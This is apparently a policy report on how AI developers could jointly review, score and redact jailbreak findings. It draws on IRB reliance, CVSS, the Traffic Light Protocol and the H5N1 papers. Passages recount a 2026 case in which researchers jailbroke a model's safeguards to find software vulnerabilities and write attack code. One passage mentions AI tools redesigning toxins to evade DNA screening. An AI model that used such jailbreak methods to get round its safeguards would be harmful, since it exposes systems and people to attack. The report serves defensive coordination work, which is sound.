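The CVE Program gives the first opportunity to assign a CVE ID to the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker. But AI developers have a reason to play down their own models' flaws, so it would be safer not to let a developer whose model did especially badly lead the review, while still asking its staff for technical help.

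The lead reviewer also needs a deadline for accepting or declining the job. For a vulnerability that is already public, the CVE rules give the most appropriate organisation 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, a supervising body decides whether the vulnerability exists. If so, that body has another organisation assign the identifier within a further 72 hours. A full review of a dangerous finding would take longer, but a reviewer could reasonably be expected to accept or decline within three days.

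### When to rely on another organisation's review

Medical researchers have the most experience with relying on a single review. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on people. A trial at ten hospitals could once need approval from ten IRBs. According to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, earlier research found that separate reviews duplicated work and could lead to contradictory decisions.

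Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required a single board to review most multi-site studies it funds, and a broader federal rule followed. The other institutions sign a reliance agreement, a contract to accept that board's review.

Some results are encouraging. In the hospital consortium described by PRIM&R, institutions took an average of 11.6 days to approve a reliance request, compared with weeks or months for a full review, though that average came from only 13 requests. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a study in which the first institution took 11 months to approve the arrangement and later ones averaged one month. In another group of studies it uses for comparison, approvals averaged two months. If later approvals kept averaging one month, the first study would have needed ten institutions in total to match that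 average.

Single review delayed other studies. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* reports that researchers had to postpone a trial by two months because single review took so long. One institution asked for a change after handing over the review, which delayed recruitment there by seven weeks. The University of Pittsburgh, which was reviewing the study for all the institutions, later reduced delays by sending out forms with the standard information already filled in.

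Much of the delay comes from setting up the arrangement. Lidz, Pivovarova and colleagues (2018), in *Reliance agreements and single IRB review of multisite research*, concluded from 102 interviews that the effort of negotiating reliance agreements was perhaps the largest obstacle. By March 2023, more than 1,080 organisations had joined a shared national agreement, which should spare them from negotiating each new agreement from scratch. AI developers could likewise sign one agreement in advance, so that they aren't still negotiating terms while a jailbreak remains unfixed.

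Institutions also repeat reviews that they have agreed to hand over. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report on a workshop attended by people from 47 institutions and other bodies. They found that most institutions relying on another's review still required an internal one, and some of these internal reviews were almost as thorough as the original. In the worked example, if the relying developers repeated half of each review, joint review would save 9 reviews instead of 18. If they repeated everything, it would take longer than separate reviews because of the time spent on matching.

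Green and colleagues concluded that many of the expected benefits had not yet appeared, and that institutions lacked the systems to test whether studies were routinely starting sooner. The published cases are too few and too different to settle the question, but they suggest that the savings come later, after participants have done the work of setting up the agreement and learning the procedure.

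Some local review is necessary because a hospital remains responsible for research on its own patients and has to check that its staff and equipment are suitable. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* reports that local conditions are the most common concern about single review, and that nobody has defined exactly what those conditions include.

AI developers could divide this work more clearly between the lead reviewer and the developers relying on its review. The lead reviewer would decide how much the finding could help an attacker and recommend whether to publish it. Each relying developer would test whether the finding worked on its own models and identify which customers were exposed. These developers would have no reason to repeat the lead reviewer's work if they received a short form with the shared facts already filled in.

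Some findings also don't justify joint review. Participants in Green and colleagues' workshop wanted exceptions for low-risk studies, which most institutions can approve locally in under two weeks. The equivalent for AI would be a minor finding that each holder can judge in an hour.

### Challenging and recording a decision

A developer that disagrees with the lead reviewer needs a way to object. Under the CVE rules, the parties should try to settle a disagreement themselves before starting a formal dispute. A record under formal dispute can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. If two organisations can't agree which of them should assign an identifier, the decision goes to the lowest-ranking body that supervises both. Competing AI developers have no such body, so their agreement would have to name someone to settle disputes.

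The lead reviewer's decision should normally stand unless another holder objects in writing within a fixed period. If someone argues that publication would be dangerous, the holders should wait for the dispute to be settled, but the wait should have a time limit so that one company can't delay publication indefinitely.

The final record should include the decision, the reasons, the model versions tested and any dissent. If another developer later reports the same finding, the coordinator can apply the earlier decision instead of starting a new review.

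A decision can also go out of date. Under the CVE rules, a change in the world can create a new vulnerability, as when faster computers made some older encryption methods insecure. A jailbreak that produced useless answers from one model may produce dangerous ones from its successor. The record should therefore state what would cause the holders to revisit the decision, such as the release of a more capable model.

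### The risk of repeating one error everywhere

The main objection to joint review is that every developer will copy the reviewer's mistakes. With the 10% error rate from the example, a single shared review would mislead every holder of a finding 10% of the time, while two separate reviewers would both be wrong 1% of the time, and three 0.1% of the time.

Separate review does worse on a different measure, the chance that at least one developer wrongly decides to publish a dangerous finding. That chance is 10% with a shared review, 19% with two separate reviews and 27% with three. But when separate reviewers compare their decisions, they can tell from a disagreement that at least one of them has made a mistake, a check that a single reviewer doesn't have.

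Having several reviewers can also make each one less careful. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* describes Jerry Menikoff's 2010 argument that responsibility becomes diffuse when many boards review the same trial, which could expose participants to undue risk. Similarly, three developers who each assume the others have checked a finding thoroughly may scrutinize it less than one reviewer who knows that everyone is relying on the result.

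The developers can reduce the danger of a shared error by sending some findings to a second reviewer. Suppose they choose 12 of the 72 findings at random, using 12 of the 18 reviews they saved. If the lead reviewer has made the same mistake on 6 findings, there is a 68% chance that the sample will include at least one of them. An error in a single finding has only a 17% chance of being sampled, so this method works reasonably well only for repeated errors.

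The developers could instead give all 15 shared findings a second review. That would bring the total to 87 reviews, only 3 fewer than if each developer reviewed its findings separately, so it would save very little time. But it would reveal disagreements before anyone publishes. The two reviewers would disagree on about 3 of the 15 findings, and someone else would have to settle those cases because the lead reviewer would be right in about half of them. A second review makes most sense for all findings that could help with weapons and a random sample of the rest.

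A second review is useful only if it is independent. In 1941 the British government and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences both assessed whether an atomic bomb was possible. Smyth considers the two assessments independent because the American committee did not see the British review. The American report was more cautious than the British one but still supported expanding the work. The separation was not complete, since officials commissioned the committee's third report partly because they had heard that the British were optimistic.

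The second reviewer of an AI finding should likewise not see the lead reviewer's conclusion, and should use different methods where possible. FAR.AI's automated grading tended to miss successful jailbreaks. If both reviewers relied on similar grading, they could agree while missing the same jailbreaks, so at least one of them should read a sample of the model's answers.

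## How can separate reviewers reach the same judgement of severity?

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, and two of Anthropic's models went offline for more than two weeks. The company and the government had no common scale for rating the jailbreak. Reviewers in a batch review could disagree just as badly over the same evidence.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

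Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was then in contact with White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

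Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

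The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and treated it as a threat to national security. Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials argued other models could produce the same results.

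Accounts of the hours before the order also differ. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. CNAS writes that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Both accounts could be true if officials made their demand and Anthropic refused it within those 90 minutes.

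Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon's researchers used a jailbreak to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. When Anthropic later tested this evidence, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the jailbreak got the model to answer some of these requests.

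Anthropic had a stake in this result, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat. Katie Moussouris, the bug-bounty specialist, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her view deserves some weight, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had reviewed the safeguards before the restrictions ended.

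The new filter ended the restrictions without settling who had been right about the jailbreak's severity. Officials may have come to accept that it was minor, or they may still have considered it serious but been satisfied with the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

The two sides did agree that they needed better criteria. They began working on a common way to judge jailbreaks while the restrictions were still in force, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian article based on POLITICO's reporting. Anthropic sent researchers to the Commerce Department to help.

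### A scale from 0 to 4

Anthropic outlined a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) on 30 June and published a fuller version within days. It worked on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to its most capable cyber models. The scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

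Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
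| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on what the output adds to an attacker's knowledge of computer security, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at handling AI models. If a jailbreak produces many false leads that only an expert could sort through, its capability gain is lower.

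Reviewers add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, they record the finding as CJS-0 regardless of the other scores, because severity should measure what attackers can do that they couldn't before. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools doesn't become dangerous because it is easy to use or widely known.

Adding the scores makes very different findings look alike. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease and 0 on the other two axes. Another might score 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both total 6, but the first could give an expert a serious new attack, while the second scores no higher than 2 on any axis.

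Reviewers can correct for some of this by raising the level, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

The ban on lowering stops a company from reducing an embarrassing score after calculating it, but the company can still give low scores on the axes in the first place. This is a risk whenever developers grade reports about their own models. A zero for capability gain is especially tempting because it ends the assessment.

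Anthropic plans to use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Capability gain depends on which tools attackers already have, so the same jailbreak can receive different scores in different years. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software.

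Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned a way into a huge number of systems when nobody else knew about it. The reviewers would then score the other three axes and could raise the total because the software was so widespread.

Now suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. The model has done the same thing as in the earlier case, but every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's examples at this end of the scale, a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials.

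Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree only because they scored a finding a month apart or compared it against different tools. Each score should come with a date and a list of the tools and models used for comparison. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score zero for capability gain. An official who disagreed would have to name something Fable 5 did that the other models could not, which is a much narrower question than whether the jailbreak was "serious".

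The moving baseline causes a problem when several developers hold the same finding. If one jailbreak works equally well on five companies' models, each company could score it zero because attackers can get the same help from the other four, and then leave it unfixed. The draft does not address this case directly. Reviewers could avoid the problem by comparing the jailbroken models with the tools attackers would have if all five companies fixed the weakness.

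A company can also misjudge discoverability if it sees only its own reports. It may score a jailbreak zero because it thinks only one trusted researcher has it. If two other companies have received the same jailbreak from unconnected people, it is evidently easier to find. Holders therefore need to match their reports with each other's before scoring them. They also need to revisit the score after a leak, since a secret jailbreak that becomes public goes from the lowest discoverability score to the highest.

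### A standing government process

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to handle jailbreak reports through a permanent process, so that officials don't have to improvise each time. After receiving a report, the agencies would reproduce the jailbreak and variations on it, and test the jailbreak on models from across the industry. They would then judge its severity, share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the danger. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

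CNAS would judge severity on four axes of its own:

- Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on, from a single prompt to many prompts in several fields.
- Depth is the kind of interaction it survives, from one question and answer to a long conversation or a task the model carries out by itself over many steps.
- Unlocks means the danger of what the model provides, from material that is already available to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
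- Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce it.

The CJS scale has no direct counterpart to depth, which can change quickly. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, then extended it to longer tasks within days. A reviewer who saw only the first version would have underestimated how useful it could become. The CJS scale also has a separate axis for the effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack, which CNAS covers only partly under diffusion.

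CNAS gives no numbers or formula for combining its axes. It proposes matching the response to the assessed severity, from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. When the danger extends beyond one model, the government could also help the likely targets strengthen their defences.

Suppose a jailbreak works on nearly every request for help with cyberattacks, including long tasks, and anyone can copy it from a public forum, but the model's answers are no better than what attackers get from existing tools. Reviewers using the CJS scale would give it zero for capability gain and stop at CJS-0. CNAS's assessors would rate it low for unlocks, fairly high for universality, and high for depth and diffusion. They have no rule for choosing between these ratings, so one assessor could dismiss the finding while another treats it as a widespread failure of the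 safeguards.

The gap widens if the same jailbreak also produces dangerous answers about biological weapons. It is still CJS-0, because the scale covers only cyber capabilities, but CNAS's assessors would now rate it highly on all four axes. The two methods agree more closely on a public jailbreak that gives attackers major new cyber capabilities. Mitchell reports that Anthropic rates one of its examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many attack tasks, at CJS-4.

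The two proposals could work together. The CJS scale needs a fair comparison with other models, and CNAS wants the government to test each jailbreak across the industry. If CAISI ran those tests, a developer would no longer have to choose the comparison that determined its own score. But the government would then both judge severity and decide whether to restrict a model. The CNAS proposal also covers only the United States.

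### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The main development since July 2026 is the Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which, according to Kumari in *Explained*, rates attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. It resembles Anthropic's scale so closely that Tom's Hardware suspects Anthropic was involved, though this is unconfirmed. Meserole lists six Forum members, including OpenAI and Meta, neither of which Anthropic named as a partner when it announced its scale.

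The Forum's four ratings each run from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The highest rating for capability gain means the jailbroken model can do roughly what it could without safeguards. The highest rating for scope requires the jailbreak to work, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

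The biggest change may be to the role of capability gain, which limits the final rating from both above and below in the Forum's draft, according to Tom's Hardware. This seems to address a weakness in Anthropic's earlier scale, where a one-point disagreement about capability gain could greatly change the rating. Suppose two reviewers assess a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use, and one gives it 0 for capability gain while the other gives it 1. The first reviewer's rating stops at CJS-0. The second reviewer adds the full score on the other three axes and reaches a rating near the top of the scale. A ceiling should lower the second rating and bring the two closer together.

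The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful, and that a developer should handle it under its ordinary policies and security ratings. Without that clarification, some companies might close the report. The framework is still a draft, and the Forum has not yet shown that members' scores agree.

Other organisations have rival scales. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8. It covers AI weaknesses in general, including tampered training data and agents that act against their users' wishes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends OWASP as a home for a jailbreak scale, because outsiders may distrust one that AI companies maintain for their own products. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits the bias.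 The worry is still reasonable, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be rated.

### How consistently do people use a shared scale?

Anthropic's scale, the Forum's framework and AIVSS all resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades, so their experience gives some idea of how much agreement a shared scale can produce.

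*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users, who scored parts of it inconsistently even for very common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated vulnerabilities from the first survey again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Most users still considered CVSS useful, but since people often disagree with their own earlier ratings, two competing companies are unlikely to agree every time.

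Small differences in scoring add up across axes. Suppose each reviewer gives the right score on each of four axes 80% of the time and is otherwise one point too high or too low, with equal probability. (These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the right scores are not at the ends of the range.) Two reviewers working independently would give identical scores on all four axes only 19% of the time. Because their errors sometimes cancel out, their totals would match 33% of the time and be within one point of each other 78% of the time. Grouping totals into a few broad levels hides most of these differences, but reviewers can still assign different levels to a finding near a boundary.

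Reviewers could agree more often if they calculated severity from measurements instead of judging it directly. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from an AI security vendor, combines four measurements: the share of companies affected (25% of the score), the share of models affected (15%), the share of subjects the jailbreak works on (30%) and the quality of the output (30%). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces output of 80% quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95 out of 10.

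Two teams with the same test results would get the same score. If the jailbreak affected all five companies and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 7.95. But on Anthropic's scale, success on more models could lower capability gain, because attackers would have more places to get the same help. 0DIN's formula is therefore better at showing how widely a weakness has spread, but it doesn't measure how much the output adds to what attackers could already do.

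Reviewers can agree on a severity score that is still a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. A high CVSS score, for example, doesn't show whether attackers are using a software flaw or can reach the computer that has it. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers the circumstances of each flaw.

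The same problem applies to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that may do little damage on a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous on a model that controls a company's servers. Holders could agree on one score for the jailbreak itself and leave each affected organisation to add its own assessment of what its model can reach.

### Settling disagreements

Even with a good scale, reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the members of a US advisory board did when they split their vote on bird flu research. The procedures below are mostly inferences from the Fable 5 dispute and from practice in other fields.

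The simplest precaution is for reviewers to score each finding separately before they discuss it. If one company announces a 4 first, the others may adjust their scores towards it. Once everyone has submitted scores, the reviewers can discuss only the axes on which they disagree. Suppose one reviewer gives capability gain a 2 and another a 0. They compare the tools each used for comparison and find that the second reviewer tested a public model the first had overlooked. Running that model again together is likely to be more productive than arguing about the number.

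If they still disagree, they can ask an outside expert. The holders should choose that person before any dispute arises, because otherwise each side will look for someone who shares its view. In the Fable 5 case, Moussouris had relevant experience, but only one side had asked her. CAISI was not a neutral choice either, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The expert may need classified knowledge to judge findings about weapons, so the holders might have to accept a government reviewer and ask for one from an agency with no power over the product.

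A developer also needs a way to appeal in writing. The developer should say which score it disputes and provide evidence, and the other side should have to answer on the same point. Anthropic could not have appealed this way on 12 June, because the order gave no specific details. The higher score could stand during the appeal, in keeping with Anthropic's rule against lowering a level. The appeal would then need a short deadline, because a mistaken high score can keep a model from legitimate users, including people who use it to defend computer systems.

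Holders could also publish how often they override the calculated level. They might report each year that reviewers scored 60 findings and raised the level of 9, including 7 at the request of outside reviewers. Such figures would reveal nothing about the jailbreaks. If reviewers raised a large share of the scores, the scale would probably need new rules. If outside reviewers requested almost every change, the companies' own reviewers might be too lenient. Holders should publish only combined figures for the whole group, because separate figures for a company with one or two findings could reveal which one was serious.

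Existing schemes specify very little of this. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a score but doesn't require a second scorer, an outside expert, an appeal or a public count. CNAS would have the government reproduce each jailbreak independently but provides no appeal for a developer that disputes the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a coordinator that would use outside specialists to grade reports. The CVE Program has a formal procedure for disputes over whether a vulnerability deserves an identifier and who should assign it, but this would not have helped Anthropic and the government agree on a score.

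## How can several organisations withhold the same details?

Suppose two developers know about the same jailbreak and agree it is severe. Each publishes a redacted report, which leaves out the details an attacker would most want. One developer hides the jailbreak's wording but names the safeguard it gets past, while the other describes the wording but hides the safeguard. A reader can see from the redactions in one report what to look for in the other. Neither report alone helps an attacker much, but a reader with both can fill in most of the gaps.

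### Why separate redactions fail

As an invented example, suppose a finding has five critical details, each organisation has a 0.9 probability of withholding each one, and all these decisions are independent. The chance that one report omits all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If three organisations publish separately, a detail stays hidden only if all three withhold it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. The chance that all five stay hidden is then 0.729⁵, or 21%. On average, someone who reads one report learns 0.5 critical details, and someone who reads all three learns about 1.4.

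To get back to 59%, each of the three organisations would have to withhold each detail about 96.5% of the time, making roughly a third as many mistakes. It is easier to agree on one redaction. If all three publish the same redacted text, the chance of hiding every detail stays at 59%.

They can do better still by pooling their judgement. Each organisation first marks the details it would remove, without seeing the others' choices. If all three then remove everything that anyone marked, a critical detail gets through only when all three have missed it, which happens one time in a thousand. But they also remove more harmless material. The table assumes that each reviewer mistakenly marks a harmless detail 10% of the time.

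| Method | Chance that all five critical details stay hidden | Share of harmless details hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one reviewer's redaction | 59% | 10% |
| Three organisations redact separately and a reader combines the reports | 21% | 0.1% |
| All remove anything that at least one of three reviewers marks | 99.5% | 27% |
| All remove anything that at least two of three reviewers mark | 87% | 3% |

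With these numbers, the two-out-of-three rule beats a single reviewer on both measures. The stricter rule makes more sense for findings about weapons, where one leaked detail could do a lot of damage. But it lets a company hide something merely embarrassing, so each mark needs a stated reason that the others can challenge.

Real organisations' errors are partly correlated, as they are in decisions to publish, so separate reports are less risky and pooling is less beneficial than the table suggests. Organisations' choices probably differ most where their interests differ. For example, a company has more reason to hide a weakness in its own filter than one in a competitor's.

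Withholding a detail from a paper also fails if the same organisation has already shown that detail in a talk. Before publishing, holders therefore need to compare the draft with everything any of them has already released on the subject.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

Organisations are more likely to withhold the same details if they start from the same rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers such rules for tests of what AI models know and can do in biology. The Forum based the tiers on expert discussions it held.

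| Tier | What it permits | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | The research question, general field, outline of the methods, models tested, main results and limitations | Anyone |
| 2. Trusted networks | Full threat models (detailed accounts of how someone might cause harm), in-depth methods, detailed analysis, and an outline of how testers boosted the model's abilities | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators |
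| 3. Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets | Those who need the information to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency |

Information moves to a wider audience only when reviewers are highly confident that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. An attention hazard arises when a report alerts people to a kind of misuse they might not have considered. The main argument for this caution is that publication, unlike withholding, is irreversible, a point that *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, makes in its review of how other fields handle dangerous research. A cautious default also helps several holders reach the same answer. If one reviewer would put a detail in Tier 1 and another in Tier 2, both treat it as Tier 2 until they resolve the disagreement.

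Under the rules, a report on a set of test questions should include one example, with anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus, removed. Results from publicly available tests should appear in full. A weakness in a particular model belongs in Tier 3, but the holder may share it more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a preset period, such as 12 months. The fact that some unnamed model has a weakness can go to Tier 2 straight away.

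Other parts of the Forum's advice leave room for two companies to decide differently. The Forum marks 8 of its 18 categories of information, including the models tested and the main findings, as dependent on the test results. Its advice on naming models is hard to apply to a released model with a serious weakness. It recommends naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside experts can then help, but it also recommends withholding the name if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk. Many experts wanted full publication of details about boosting a model's abilities, but there was no consensus, so the Forum suggests publishing something more general, such as the number of hours the testers spent.

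The tiers themselves can also reveal information. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, while a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may publish little beyond the overall risk level. If companies consistently followed this pattern, a very short report would suggest a worrying result. Holders could reduce this problem by using a standard form and keeping reports of good and bad results similar in length, though they would still have to state the risk level.

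### Labels for who may receive a document

The Forum's tiers are mainly about content. They don't mark documents to show recipients whether they may forward them. Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this. The current version comes from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adopted it in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

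The middle column below follows FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The match with the Forum's tiers is an inference.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Closest Forum tier |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it | 3 |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | 3 |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | 2 |
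| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | 2 |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | 1 |

Recipients must get explicit permission from the source to share more widely than the label allows. The source can also add restrictions, which recipients must follow.

Some of the definitions could cause problems for AI findings. An engineer who receives a jailbreak marked RED can't show it to the colleague who would repair the filter, so AMBER+STRICT is usually a better choice for a working jailbreak. Plain AMBER allows sharing with clients, and an outside evaluator's clients may be competing developers. Telling them could be useful if they have the same weakness, but the source should make that choice deliberately. If the source doesn't define "community" for GREEN, recipients should assume it means everyone in cybersecurity and defence, which is far too broad for a finding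 about biological weapons.

FIRST does not intend the protocol's labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a document sent to a government agency might still become public, whatever its label. The protocol also doesn't set rules on encryption, and it relies on recipients to keep their word.

Holders need both labels and content rules because neither is enough alone. If two companies mark their reports CLEAR after removing different details, a reader could combine the reports to recover what each left out. Even if both companies remove the same details from their public versions, those details could still leak if someone forwards an unlabelled full version.

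### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

In 2011 a US advisory board had the chance to redact two overlapping papers together. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to estimate how flu might spread in people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

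The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Because the same board had seen both papers, it could check that neither revealed what the other withheld, which two journals with separate advisers could not easily have done.

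The board also wanted responsible scientists with a need to know to receive the missing details, but no system existed for this. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 discussed building one and recognised that it would be difficult to create and regulate quickly, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). They preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and security and an effort to explain the research to the public.

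Export law was one obstacle. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, mentions US and Dutch rules on exporting sensitive information. Such rules often cover technical documents as well as equipment, as Wasil and colleagues note, so emailing the methods to a foreign laboratory could need a licence. Somebody would also have had to decide which flu researchers and health officials around the world qualified to receive the details, check their identities and stop them from passing the details on. The journals were waiting to publish, which left little time to settle any of this.

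Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board considered the two papers separately this time. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would share less with the United States if it appeared to be withholding useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its benefits for monitoring would not come soon.

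Even the majority did not approve Fouchier's paper as written. They wanted scientific clarifications, and they wanted the paper to leave out certain additional information that, according to CIDRAP, Fouchier had given the board. So the board replaced a broad redaction with a much narrower one.

The board said it reversed its recommendation because new information had changed its view of the risks and benefits, as quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, alleged in a leaked letter that government officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the reversal. Members may also have been influenced by the lack of a private way to share the details, because redaction would have kept health officials as well as attackers from seeing them. The board did not give this reason, but it urged the government to create such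 a channel quickly because it expected more findings that only some people should see.

The head of the National Institutes of Health and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to The Scientist, and the papers appeared in full in May and June.

Researchers have sometimes shared sensitive details privately on a small scale. Wasil and colleagues describe a group that discovered a new form of a lethal nerve toxin in 2012, left its genetic sequence out of the initial publication and gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. That was simpler than the H5N1 bird flu case because the group only had to reach colleagues who could help with one task, whereas the H5N1 details were potentially useful to health officials in many countries.

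### DNA screening and the IBBIS scheme

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study that had the kind of private route the board had lacked. The study was about the software that DNA manufacturers use to check each order for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it.

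*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) extended the test to 72 proteins. Results varied between screening tools, and some tools flagged almost none of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. Detection improved greatly after the companies repaired their software. The team used computer predictions to judge which versions might work, so the study is evidence of a gap in screening but not of how many redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

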